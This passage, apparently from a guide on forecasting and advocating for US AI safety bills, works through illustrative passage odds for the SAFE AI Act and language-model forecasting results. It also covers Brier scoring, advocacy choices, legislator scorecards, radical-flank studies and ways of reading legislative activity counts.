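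Nobody has measured these ratios for federal AI bills because too few have become law. The ratios below are illustrative guesses, informed by the direction and rough strength of the effects found in research on sponsors, co-sponsors and opposition. Each has a central value and a range that a reasonable person might defend. The last column shows the final probability as that ratio varies and the others stay at their central values.

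| Feature of the SAFE AI Act in 2027–28 | Central ratio | Range | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lead sponsors in the majority party | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.5% to 1.9% |
| A Republican partner | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 1.4% to 2.1% |
| Unusual public and congressional attention | 2.0 | 1.0 to 4.0 | 0.9% to 3.3% |
| Strict duties that industry is likely to oppose | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.9% to 2.9% |
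| No preemption for a president who wants it | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.8 | 0.9% to 2.7% |

The central ratios multiply to 0.672, so the new odds are 0.672/39, or 0.0172. This corresponds to a probability of 0.0172/1.0172, or 1.7 per cent.

Arithmetic limits how high some of the ratios can be. Democrats will hold about 60 per cent of House seats, so if members of both parties introduce bills at the same rate, about 60 per cent of failed bills will have a majority sponsor. Even if every successful bill also had one, the ratio for a majority sponsor would be only 100/60, or about 1.7, so a ratio of 5 would be a mistake.

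A forecaster can also easily count the same obstacle twice. The bills used to calculate the 2.5 per cent figure also needed 60 votes in the Senate and a president's signature, so the forecaster should adjust for those requirements only to the extent that this bill is more or less likely than a typical AI bill to meet them. The last two features in the table may also overlap, since a president might oppose the bill mainly because AI companies do. If they overlap completely, the calculation should include only one of their ratios. Dropping the one for preemption raises the result to 3.3 per cent.

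Choosing the lowest value for every ratio gives 0.15 per cent, and choosing the highest gives 12 per cent, about 80 times as much. Few people would choose either extreme for every ratio, but the gap shows how much a figure like 1.7 per cent depends on its assumptions. Attention adds more uncertainty than any other factor in the table. Another serious AI incident could justify a ratio of 4, while a quiet year could bring it close to 1.

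The base rate covers introduced bills, but SAFE AI is still a draft. With a 95 per cent chance that a sponsor introduces it, the estimate for passage under its own name falls to 1.6 per cent.

Breaking the path into stages gives a rough check. Suppose the House has a 35 per cent chance of passing the bill once a member introduces it, the Senate then has a 20 per cent chance, and Trump then has a 30 per cent chance of signing. The result is:

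0.95 × 0.35 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 2.0 per cent

The agreement is only partly reassuring, since the same person could easily pick both sets of numbers to match. But this version shows where the bill is weak. Doubling its chance in the House to 70 per cent would still leave its overall chance at 4 per cent. A House vote would be a real achievement for the sponsors, but a forecaster would learn little from it about the president.

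### Dividing the chance of success

The SAFE AI text has more ways to become law inside another bill. The House members working on the subject already cooperate. Beyer, Jacobs, Trahan and Obernolte were among ten members, three of them Republicans, who signed a letter to House leaders in September (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). If leaders decide to move a frontier bill, they may well ask these members to merge their texts, and at most one of the current titles would survive.

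It helps here to start from the whole subject and work down. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Congress enacts some frontier law with a power to block models by January 2029. The SAFE AI Act under its own name accounts for 1.6 points of that, which leaves 8.4. If a third of the remaining laws would take their testing and blocking rules mainly from the SAFE AI text, the chance of passage inside another bill is 2.8 per cent. Rounded, the forecast is:

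| Outcome by 3 January 2029 | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| Law under its own name | 2% |
| Law inside another bill | 3% |
| Failure | 95% |

Estimating the chance of any law on the subject first also prevents a common error. Someone who forecasts each bill separately might give SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER 8 per cent each. Because Congress is unlikely to pass more than one of them, these estimates add up to nearly a one in four chance of a frontier law, which the forecaster might not notice.

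The total of 5 per cent matches the starting estimate for any federal AI bill, counting bills enacted as part of other laws, because SAFE AI's advantages and problems roughly cancel out. The exercise adds a list of developments that would change the estimate, with a rough idea of how much.

Suppose, for example, that half of the bills that eventually become law have had a committee markup by the end of their first year, but only 5 per cent of those that fail have had one. The ratio is then 10, and a markup of SAFE AI in 2027 would raise its chance of enactment from the 1.7 per cent for an introduced bill to about 15 per cent. If there is no markup by then, the chance falls to 0.9 per cent, because half of the eventual laws but 95 per cent of the failures would lack one, a ratio of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53. Forecasters often raise an estimate when a committee acts but forget to lower it when nothing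 happens for a year.

### What forecasting models achieve

Researchers have tried to automate this work. John Nay's *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model* (2017) covered nearly 70,000 bills introduced in Congress from 2001 to 2015. Nay trained models on earlier Congresses and tested them on later ones. For newly introduced bills, context, such as whether the sponsor was in the majority, predicted the outcome better than the text did. The text was the better predictor when the models used the latest version of each bill, perhaps because bills that advance get rewritten along the way. Combining text and context always worked best. Nay's models predate today's language models, but context is still important.

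PolicyCast, the 2026 dataset by Le and colleagues, includes a test on 99 AI bills, of which 38 became law and 61 failed. PolicyCast scores predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of enacted bills and the share of failed bills that a method predicts correctly. A method that always predicts failure would be correct for about 62 per cent of these bills but would score only 0.5, because it would miss every bill that became law.

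| What the prediction used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only whether the bill was a US federal one | 0.86 |
| A language model reading the bill's text | 0.80 |
| A language model with the text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Several language model agents combined | 0.96 |

Le and colleagues found that a rule based on a single fact estimated a bill's chances better than a language model given the full text. The rule still did better when the model was also given the rate at which such bills had passed.

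However, the rule doesn't help estimate the SAFE AI Act's chances. Its score comes from separating federal bills, which nearly always fail, from bills elsewhere, which pass more often. It therefore gives the same prediction for SAFE AI, MONITOR and a bill to fund an AI scholarship.

Earlier events, such as a hearing or an endorsement, could help tell federal bills apart, but the improvement from 0.86 to 0.89 is small. With 38 successes and 61 failures, it is equivalent to predicting two or three more successes correctly, or about four more failures. All of the improvement came from the bills with recorded events, and 64 per cent of the bills had none.

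The results also suffer from contamination, which happens when a model has already seen the answers. The score of 0.96 relies on models trained after 64 per cent of the bills had been decided, and such a model may remember that California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Le and colleagues warn that the passage scores are not a fully controlled test of forecasting, because their records of which models and bills they used are incomplete. Hindsight can also bias the choice of evidence, since an analyst who knows that a bill passed is likely to pick out events that seem to explain it. When Le and colleagues checked the earlier events for 50 policies, 229 of the events they kept cited analyses published after the date of the bill.

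The outcome of the SAFE AI Act cannot be in a model's training data, so the model's prediction for it will probably be less accurate than its predictions for old bills.

A prediction of passage would also be less reliable for federal AI bills than it was in the test, because 38 per cent of the test bills became law, compared with 2.5 per cent of federal AI bills. Suppose a model correctly classifies 89 per cent of successes and 89 per cent of failures. Out of 1,000 federal AI bills, of which 25 will become law, it would flag 22 of the 25 successes and 107 of the 975 failures. Only 17 per cent of the flagged bills would become law. That is about seven times the average rate, so the shortlist is useful, but reporting that "the model predicts passage" would be very misleading, because most flagged bills would fail.

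For now, a language model is probably more helpful for collecting a bill's history and finding arguments a forecaster has missed than for supplying the final probability. Forecasters can record its estimate beside their own and compare the scores later to see which deserves more trust.

### Scoring forecasts and keeping a record

One bill's outcome isn't enough to judge a forecast of 5 per cent, because failure is also consistent with a forecast of 1 or 20 per cent. Judging a forecaster's accuracy requires many predictions and a way to score them.

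The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.04 if the bill fails and 0.64 if it passes, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Because the differences are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

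Rare events make the score harder to interpret. Take 40 bills, one of which becomes law, and three forecasters:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% for every bill | 0.0250 |
| 2.5% for every bill | 0.0244 |
| 20% for five bills, including the one that passes, and 1% for the other 35 | 0.0201 |

It is fairer to compare each score with the base rate's than with 0.25, because even the first two forecasters, which use no information about individual bills, score far better than 0.25. The third forecaster's score is 18 per cent lower than the base rate's, which is a real improvement. But the improvement depends on a single law. If the one success had been among the other 35 bills, the same forecaster would have done worse than the base rate.

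The best remedy is to forecast more events, particularly ones that happen sooner and more often than enactment. A record for the three bills might begin with these entries, all dated 5 December 2026. The probabilities are again illustrative.

| Question | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will any of the three bills become law in the current Congress? | 3 January 2027 | 0.1% |
| Will a member introduce the SAFE AI Act in the next Congress? | 31 March 2027 | 85% |
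| Will a Republican senator co-sponsor any of the three or a companion to one? | 30 June 2027 | 25% |
| Will Obernolte co-sponsor a version of FRONTIER? | 31 December 2027 | 45% |
| Will a House committee mark up any of the three? | 31 December 2027 | 50% |
| Will the SAFE AI Act become law under its own name? | 3 January 2029 | 2% |
| Will its main rules become law inside another bill? | 3 January 2029 | 3% |

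Each entry also needs a line explaining the reasoning, including any ratios, and naming the source that will settle the question, such as Congress's official bill pages. When the estimate changes, the forecaster should add a new dated entry and keep the old one unchanged. Otherwise the forecaster may remember the last forecast before the outcome as the only one, and an estimate that rose from 2 to 90 per cent on the day of the final vote would seem better than it was.

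After a year or two, the record can also show whether the probabilities were accurate. About one in five of the events given a 20 per cent chance should have happened. With 20 such forecasts, the expected number is four, but anything from two to six would be unremarkable because luck matters a lot in a sample that small. If ten of the events happened, the forecaster has been too pessimistic about Congress and should raise the next set of estimates.

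## Deciding what safety advocates should do with a bill

A low chance of passage doesn't settle whether an advocacy group should work on a bill. A bill with a 5 per cent chance can deserve months of work if the law would be very valuable, and a bill with a 60 per cent chance can deserve opposition if it would do harm. A group has six main choices:

| Choice | When it makes most sense | Main risk |
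|---|---|---|
| Draft a bill | No existing bill does the job, and a legislator wants to sponsor one | Months of work on a text that never moves |
| Endorse | The bill is good enough as written | Less leverage over later changes |
| Seek amendments | Changes that the sponsor might accept would make the bill good | The sponsor refuses after long bargaining |
| Stay neutral | The bill does little, or its benefits and harms roughly cancel out | Legislators take silence for consent |
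| Oppose | The bill would be worse than no law and might pass | The group offends sponsors it will need later |
| Ignore | The bill has no chance and little likely influence | The text reappears in a must-pass bill |

Endorsements probably help a bill most early in the process. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) studied the endorsements that members of Congress cite in "Dear Colleague" letters. Support from well-connected groups brought in co-sponsors and swayed members who knew little about a bill. These groups had less direct influence later, but bills with more endorsing organisations and more co-sponsors were more likely to pass. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues found no clear effect of co-sponsor numbers, but they measured legislators' overall records instead of the progress of individual bills. A small AI safety group may therefore achieve more by recruiting a well-connected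 partner than by issuing its own statement.

Bullock's article on the Great American AI Act is a good example of seeking amendments. Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good, but named three changes that would improve it. The bill should limit preemption to the subjects its federal rules cover, allow employees to report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law, and specify what happens if an auditor finds a company's safeguards inadequate. Trahan's office had already signalled that it might fix the whistleblower and audit provisions.

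The preemption clause was harder to negotiate over because people disagreed about what it meant. Bullock called it sweeping, while a reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, called it extremely narrow. Its key phrase, "specifically regulating", appears in no existing preemption law, so there is no firm precedent for how to read it. Bullock expected most of the AI safety community to support the bill or stay neutral if the sponsors could show that the narrow reading was right. If the sponsors already read the clause narrowly, they would have given up little by amending it to say so.

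### A simple value calculation

The value of working on a bill can be written as:

*V* = *p* × *W* + *L* − *C*

Here *p* is the chance of passage, and *W*, which can be negative, is how much better the law would be than no law. *L* is the bill's effect on later laws, and *C* is the staff time, money and goodwill used on the bill. *W*, *L* and *C* need the same units. The numbers below are invented.

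| | Strict bill | Modest bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passage | 3% | 40% |
| Worth of the law | 100 | 25 |
| Effect on later law | 4 | 0 |
| Cost | 2 | 3 |
| Value | 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 | 10 + 0 − 3 = 7 |

The modest bill comes out ahead, but changing any one of these assumptions would reverse the ranking:

- The strict bill's chance of passage is above 5 per cent.
- The strict bill's effect on later law is above 6.
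- The modest bill's chance of passage is below 32 per cent.
- The modest law is worth less than 20.
- The modest bill makes later laws worse by more than 2, for example by using up political attention.

Nobody can reliably tell a 3 per cent chance from a 5 per cent one, so the formula can't settle a close choice. Colleagues can use it to find which assumption they disagree about. In this example, more than half of the strict bill's benefit comes from its effect on later law, which is the hardest part to measure. If the bill provoked a backlash worth −1 instead, the bill's total value would be zero.

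The table values each bill as a whole, but a group also needs to estimate how much difference its own work would make. Suppose a month of staff time would raise either the modest bill's chance of becoming law from 40 to 41 per cent, which is worth 0.25, or the strict bill's from 3 to 3.2 per cent, which is worth 0.2. If the modest bill already has a large coalition and the group would add only half a percentage point, that work is worth 0.125. The group should then work on the strict bill, even though the modest bill is worth more overall.

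How hard a bill is to pass depends partly on what its opponents do. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that one industry campaign group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025. A bill that attracts that kind of spending is harder to pass than its text would suggest.

Opposing a bill can win allies as well as lose them. When ARI campaigned against the Great American AI Act's preemption clause, it published a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers of both parties in 42 states, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). ARI's advertisements against preemption may also have helped change Trahan's mind, or Trahan may have changed position for other reasons and resented the advertisements.

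### Scorecards and doomed bills

Many interest groups publish scorecards that rate legislators on selected votes. In *Rewarding Dysfunction*, Gelman used scorecards and campaign advertisements to study who rewards majority parties for dead-on-arrival bills. Voters seemed an unlikely audience, because many of these bills concern obscure subjects such as farm dust. Allied interest groups pay closer attention. They used these bills more often to credit legislators than to punish them, and the political rewards were greater than for bills that could pass.

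Gelman thinks groups have two reasons to want a vote on a doomed bill. The vote shows which legislators are reliable friends, so groups know whom to help at the next election. It also commits allies to the group's preferred policy. Gelman's later book, *Losing to Win*, models the relationship between groups and the party as an auction in which groups bid for space on the party's agenda.

Groups that rate legislators on AI risk encouraging messaging bills by rewarding them. Few AI bills reach the floor, so a scorecard is likely to rely on sponsorship, which takes almost no effort. A senator who sponsors five bills with no chance of passing could outscore one who spends a year getting a testing requirement into the defence act.

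The choice of votes also matters, as Kisaalita (2020) argues about interest group ratings in general in *Pick Your Poison*. Suppose legislators vote on three strict AI bills that fail and one audit bill that passes. One legislator supports only the strict bills, and another supports only the audit bill. They score 75 and 25 per cent if the scorecard counts all four votes, but 0 and 100 per cent if it counts only the bill that passed.

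A scorecard could avoid this by rating positions and work separately. The work rating would credit actions such as persuading a chair to hold a markup, recruiting a partner from the other party or getting text into a must-pass bill. Position votes still deserve some credit, because they can commit a party to the group's policy. Publishing the criteria before the session would make it harder for the group to pick votes that make its allies look good.

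### Whether to take the bill on offer

People who agree that AI could cause a disaster disagree about when to accept an imperfect bill. Salib (2025) argued in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* for accepting targeted bills when they are available. The article appeared in June 2025, just after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and before the governor had decided on it.

Salib was answering writers who took catastrophic risk seriously but opposed the bills meant to reduce it. Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, wanted "a more centralized approach". By Salib's account, Frazier had four objections to the New York bill:

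- Its fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones.
- The attorney general had limited resources and might use them badly.
- Words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous.
- There might not be enough independent auditors.

In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) had made similar criticisms of SB 1047 and argued that only the federal government should regulate AI models themselves. They also worried that one state's attitude to risk might not represent the country's. Ball then helped write a draft federal bill to override such laws. A co-author of that draft wrote in *Making SB 1047 Illegal* that it was "not enough to stop SB 1047."

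Salib replied that nearly every law has vague terms and an underfunded enforcer, so these objections would defeat any law. The RAISE Act also dealt with several of these objections better than most AI bills do. It covered only developers that spent at least $100 million on training, let them choose their own safeguards and ruled out private lawsuits. A single state law could not create a patchwork, and Congress could still preempt state laws later if they began to conflict. Salib thought rejecting the bill made sense only for someone who could describe a better law and had reason to think Congress would offer it.

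Events since then mostly support Salib on Congress, which had still not passed a frontier AI law eighteen months later. Salib also expected that a failed bill would probably lead to worse law or none. The evidence from California is more mixed, since the veto of SB 1047 led to a law within a year, though a weaker one. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047. The veto was therefore a major setback for people who wanted liability, but only a minor one for people who mainly wanted published safety plans.

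Salib's argument works best for bills that only add rules. The RAISE Act left other states free to go further, but the Great American AI Act would have stopped them. Bullock feared that the federal act could lock in the rules of 2026 while models kept improving. If the new federal rules are worth 25 and the state laws they would prevent are worth 30, then *W* is −5, and any increase in the bill's chance of passage makes the expected outcome worse.

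### Campaigns for a ban and campaigns for audits

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals sent Senate leaders their minimum terms for a federal AI law, in a letter published by ARI (2026). They asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government instead of companies, and wrote that "[a]uditing of AI models must be both mandatory and conducted independently." They also wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws. The Alliance for Secure AI, which signed the letter, had argued that summer in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that a federal framework would give "the statutory clarity that we all need".

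A week later Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Campaigners had called for something similar in October 2025, in a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. They wanted "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and strong public support for it.

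People who want a ban can still prefer binding audits to nothing, and the two campaigns overlap. The Future of Life Institute also signed the September letter, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt.

Much of the disagreement is about whether testing could find a dangerous model and whether the government could then stop it in time. If both are possible, an audit law would provide much of the protection of a ban and have a far better chance of passing. If audits would miss the danger, a company could follow every rule and still cause a catastrophe. An audit law would then be worth much less, and its main benefit would be the information and expertise it gave the government.

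The letter's terms also leave its signers with a hard decision about the revised FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal safety standards. Under a strict reading of the letter, they should not support the bill, even if it is the only one that can pass. Publishing minimum terms lets negotiators know what a coalition wants, but it also makes it more embarrassing for the coalition to accept less.

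### Whether a ban makes milder bills look reasonable

Supporters of a strict bill sometimes argue that it helps milder ones by making them look moderate. Social movement researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. The effect can also be negative if the strict bill makes the whole movement look extreme.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 people. Participants read about an activist group whose tactics and agenda varied separately, and then about a moderate group whose description never changed. In the climate experiment, radical tactics meant damaging property and throwing stones at cars, while moderate tactics meant marches and teach-ins. The radical agenda was to end all fossil fuel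 use within a year, and the moderate one was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years.

| First group | Support for the moderate group, animal rights | Support for the moderate group, climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.8 |

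The two experiments used different scales, but in each, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations on average, a small effect. The radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderate group. Radical tactics and radical agendas both reduced support for the group that adopted them.

A bill to ban superintelligence pursues a radical agenda through very moderate tactics, since introducing a bill is a highly conventional political step. The closest comparison is between the top two rows. Support for the moderate group was slightly higher in the second row in both experiments, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that introducing a ban would help a milder bill.

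Other experiments also tested protest groups. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, used fake newspaper articles about a British campaign over university catering (485 people) and an American one against fracking (455 people). Kane (2025) summarises the result in *Replication of The Radical Flank* as more support for moderates and less for radicals, with a qualification for the American study. In *They're going too far*, a pre-registered experiment with 1,407 adults in Austria, moderate climate activists gained public support by openly distancing themselves from radicals. An AI group might gain support in the same way by criticising a ban, but could lose the goodwill of allies who support the ban.

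None of these studies tested legislators. Participants in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues also read about both groups close together, which the researchers say may make a contrast between them more likely. A senator hears about AI bills over many months, often from lobbyists who have an incentive to claim that a modest audit bill is the first step towards a ban.

A strict bill could still help in negotiations, because a company that fears a ban may accept audits to avoid it. The evidence for this flank effect would be stronger if a company or a sceptical senator had privately cited the ban as a reason to support something milder. Until someone finds such a case, advocates should assume the effect adds very little to a strict bill's value.

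### Reading a session's activity

Both sides of the AI debate can use bill counts to make legislatures look more active than they are. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (March 2026) cited more than 800 state bills as "a remarkable volume of regulatory interest". A safety group could use the same number to claim that lawmakers are demanding safety rules.

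Adler (2025) found in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* that about 40 per cent of the bills in such totals did not really seem to be about AI. Of the rest, about 90 per cent put no specific requirements on AI developers. That leaves about 60 out of 1,000 bills, which would produce 12 laws if one in five passed. The Consumer Federation of America reached a similar number of bills using a tracker limited to general rules for private organisations. In July 2025 the tracker listed 56 bills, six of which had passed.

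Counts of enacted laws need the same care. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* includes 43 state budget laws from 2023 to 2025 in its count, most of which don't directly regulate private companies. Some of these laws paid for AI projects on invasive species and wildfire forecasting.

| Signal | What it indicates | How people misstate it |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | Legislators' interest in the subject | Treating every bill as a likely regulation |
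| Co-sponsors | Early support, especially if they come from both parties | Calling a bill broadly bipartisan because it has one partner from the other party |
| Hearing | The chair wants information or publicity | Implying that a vote is near |
| Markup | The chair probably expects a committee majority | Saying "Congress approved" when only a committee did |
| Floor vote | Members' public positions, and real support if the vote is on final passage | Citing a vote on a large package as support for one clause |
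| Company support | What the company will accept, if it names a text | Presenting support for talks or for "regulation" as support for a bill |

The speed with which a bill is introduced can also mislead advocates about its chances of becoming law. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* praised how quickly the FRONTIER Act followed its discussion draft, but the bill then sat in committee.

News about negotiations can go out of date within days. On 10 September 2026 Gold reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. The next day Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described difficulties ahead for the same talks. On 14 September Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that the talks could advance that week and that OpenAI was their strongest supporter. The talks had stalled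 by the end of the month. All of these reports may have been accurate when published, but a group that moved staff onto the bill after the first one would have done better to wait for a markup notice.

A group can review a legislative session in six steps:

1. Choose a tracker and a definition of an AI bill before the session starts, and use the same ones every year.
2. Remove resolutions and duplicate companion bills, then list separately the bills that would put duties on AI developers.
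3. Record how far each listed bill got, the date, and who stopped it if that is known.
4. Search budgets and other must-pass bills for text from the bills that failed.
5. Apply the seven-question checklist to the final text of each new law.
6. Compare the results with the group's forecasts and with the time it spent on each bill, and use the differences to plan the next session.
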